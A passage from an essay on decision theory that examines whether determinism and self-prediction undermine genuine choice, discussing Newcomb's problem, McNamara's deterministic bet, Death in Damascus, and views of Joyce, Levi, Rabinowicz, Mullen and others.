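A commenter made a similar point with a calculator. Its circuits determine that it will show 83 for 71 + 12, but it still shows 83 *because* that is the sum. If we ran a person as a program in a datacenter, she would weigh her options as she does now, and her conclusion would explain what she did. Panickssery replied that this is the wrong level for decision theory, which is about choosing the best act in the moment. She asked how someone who isn't already a one-boxing agent could become one when facing the boxes.

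Her question is a good one, and much the same as the earlier objection to implicit precommitments. It challenges the use of timeless-counterfactuals as advice, but it doesn't show that people whose acts are predictable make no choices.

### Deterministic bets as decision problems

A more limited view is that determinism undermines only certain peculiar decisions. McNamara reports that Joyce (2016) and Solomon argued that cases like Ahmed's bets are not genuine decision problems, apparently because nobody who faces one can see herself as free. If so, Suzie's bets aren't a counterexample to causal decision theory, which applies only to agents who have a decision to make. Joyce told McNamara that he doesn't think being certain of determinism generally prevents people from seeing themselves as free. He regards the difficulty as specific to some of these problems.

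A natural explanation of what is special about these cases is that the facts about the past that matter to the agent's payoff also settle her act. Usually they don't, so someone who is certain of determinism can still think "whatever the past was like, I can do either of these". For example, she can carry an umbrella or leave it whatever the weather is. Suzie can't think this, because her payoff depends on which bet the past determines.

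McNamara disagrees, and opens his paper with a bet that makes his position attractive. If you accept the bet, you win $1 if P is true and lose $1 if P is false, where P is the proposition that the past and the laws of nature determine that you accept. You are certain of determinism but don't know what you will do. Accepting would make P true, so you would be sure to win the dollar. McNamara compares this to "accepting free money".

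Most people would know what to do here and would think that anyone who refused the bet had made a mistake, which is evidence that the bet is a real decision problem. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Joyce could say that we find the answer obvious only when we forget that the past has already settled the choice. But excluding every case in which a payoff depends on what the agent is determined to do would rule out some very easy questions along with the hard ones.

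The exclusion may also rule out more than causal decision theorists want. *Against Newcomb* (2025) reports an argument by José Luis Bermúdez that Newcomb's problem, on Ahmed's reading, is not a decision problem. The post argues that the problem never happens and that anyone who believes they are in it should reconsider. It quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who wrote that the situation, as people intend it, "simply cannot occur".

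Computer programs, at least, can face something very like Newcomb's problem. As Leong points out in *Decisions*, Omega could be a program with access to the contestant's source code. It could run the code once to make its prediction and fill the box, then again to let the contestant choose. A skeptic would have to say that the contestant doesn't decide anything, even if it compares both options and acts on the result.

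The table sets out what each position implies for the two kinds of counterfactual.

| Position | When an agent has a choice | Point-counterfactuals | Timeless-counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon | when comparing alternatives produces the act | one way to fill in "would" | another way to fill in "would" |
| Leong | when we add constructed alternatives | useful but inconsistent | preferred, if consistent |
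| shminux | never, except in an observer's mind | mental errors | ordinary possible worlds |
| Lewis | when she is able to act otherwise | show what she can bring about | don't show what she can bring about |
| List | when her psychological state allows several acts | fit predictors that can err | fit predictors that can't err |
| Panickssery | when nobody can predict her against her will | right for free agents | compare kinds of agent, not choices |
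| Joyce and Solomon | when she can see herself as free | safe from Ahmed's bets | not needed to answer those bets |

### Predicting one's own act

Several of these positions depend on what an agent may believe about her own choice while she is making it. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a deliberating agent can't assign any probability to her options, a view Levi summarized by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

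We can often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by asking what she would pay for a bet on it, but one of their arguments is that this doesn't work when the event is her own choice. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth $1 more to you. Someone offers you a ticket that pays $5 if you choose coffee. You should buy it at any price below $4 and then choose coffee, however unlikely you thought coffee was beforehand. The price you would pay therefore depends on your preferences rather than your credence.

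They also argue that such probabilities would be useless, because an agent chooses by comparing the values of her options and doesn't need to know how likely she is to choose each one.

Rabinowicz examined both arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that an agent can deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. The betting argument shows that one way of measuring a credence fails, but the credence may still exist. Self-predictions also have uses, as in the earlier choice about whether to pay a fee to avoid tax on the winnings.

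Skyrms gave these credences a larger role. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and waits in the city he predicted. Let q be your credence that you will go to Aleppo, and suppose Death's predictions are perfect. By the point rule, your chance of survival is 1 − q if you go and q if you stay. If you are 70 percent sure that you will go, staying looks better, so you become less sure that you will go. The two options look equally good only at q = 0.5. According to Schwarz, Skyrms sometimes treats being undecided as just having credences like these about what you will do.

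Self-predictions can also lead an agent badly astray, as they do in McNamara's bet. If P concerns the actual past and the actual laws, your act has no influence on it, and since you are certain of determinism, your credence in P equals your credence p that you will accept. The point rule then gives:

U(accept) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

U(decline) = 0

To someone who starts out 30 percent sure that they will accept, accepting seems to be worth −$0.40. They lean toward declining, which lowers that probability and makes accepting look even worse. To someone who starts at 60 percent, accepting seems to be worth $0.20, so they become surer that they will accept, and they win the dollar. The same rule leads two people with the same preferences to opposite choices because they started with different guesses about what they would do. Under the timeless rule, read as a rule about consistent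 counterfactuals, accepting is worth $1 to both of them.

Joyce's *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?* (2007) replies to Richard Jeffrey, who had developed evidential decision theory and had come to think that Newcomb problems are not really decisions. Jeffrey argued that the agent has too much evidence linking her act to the prediction to see herself as choosing freely. Joyce thinks a deliberating agent has more control over her beliefs about what she will do, because making up her mind gives her new evidence that can outweigh everything she knew before. She therefore can't conclude from a record of what people like her usually choose that she must choose the same.

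If Joyce is right, an agent can deliberate even when she has strong evidence about what she will do. Simone is 99 percent sure that she will refuse her bet, but she can still consider whether to accept it. An agent's *certainty* about her own act causes more trouble, but it still matters how she became certain. Someone offered $5 or $10 may be sure that she will take the $10 because she can see that it is more. Her certainty comes from comparing the options, so it doesn't undermine the comparison.

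In the comments on Salamon's post, Yudkowsky argued that an agent calculates the consequences of its options because it doesn't yet know which act is *best*, not because it doesn't yet know what it will do, as one commenter had suggested. An agent that does whatever it expects to do could hear "I know you'll shoot yourself", reply "OK thanks!" and do it. Another commenter compared this to a calculator that answers 2 + 2 with "whatever I output for 2 + 2", which would be correct whatever it displayed. The program makes a similar mistake when it takes the $5 because it has proved that it will.

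Deliberation requires that the agent be uncertain about what it will do and that the act depend on the agent's conclusion about what is best. You may be unsure whether you are about to sneeze, but you don't deliberate about it, because your view of whether sneezing would be best usually has no effect on whether you sneeze.

Mullen (2018) has a more demanding account, on which an agent's options are typically the *decisions* she is certain she can make. This handles the locked door, because the person inside can be sure she can decide to leave without being sure she can leave. But an agent who is certain of determinism believes that only one decision is compatible with the past and the laws, and she doesn't know which. If "can" means compatible with the past and the laws, she isn't certain she can make any particular decision, so she has no options. If "can" means having an ability in something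 like Lewis's sense, she may be certain she can make either decision. Mullen's account therefore needs some form of compatibilism if people who believe in determinism are to have options.

An agent who doesn't yet know what she will choose has several courses of events to compare, but they may not include the ones a two-boxer needs. For each prediction Omega might have made, the point rule compares the outcome of taking one box with the outcome of taking both. If the agent is certain that Omega predicted correctly, she is sure even before she decides that one of those two outcomes won't happen. Her uncertainty about her choice therefore can't justify the comparison, though a two-boxer can defend it with Lewis's account of what people are able to do.
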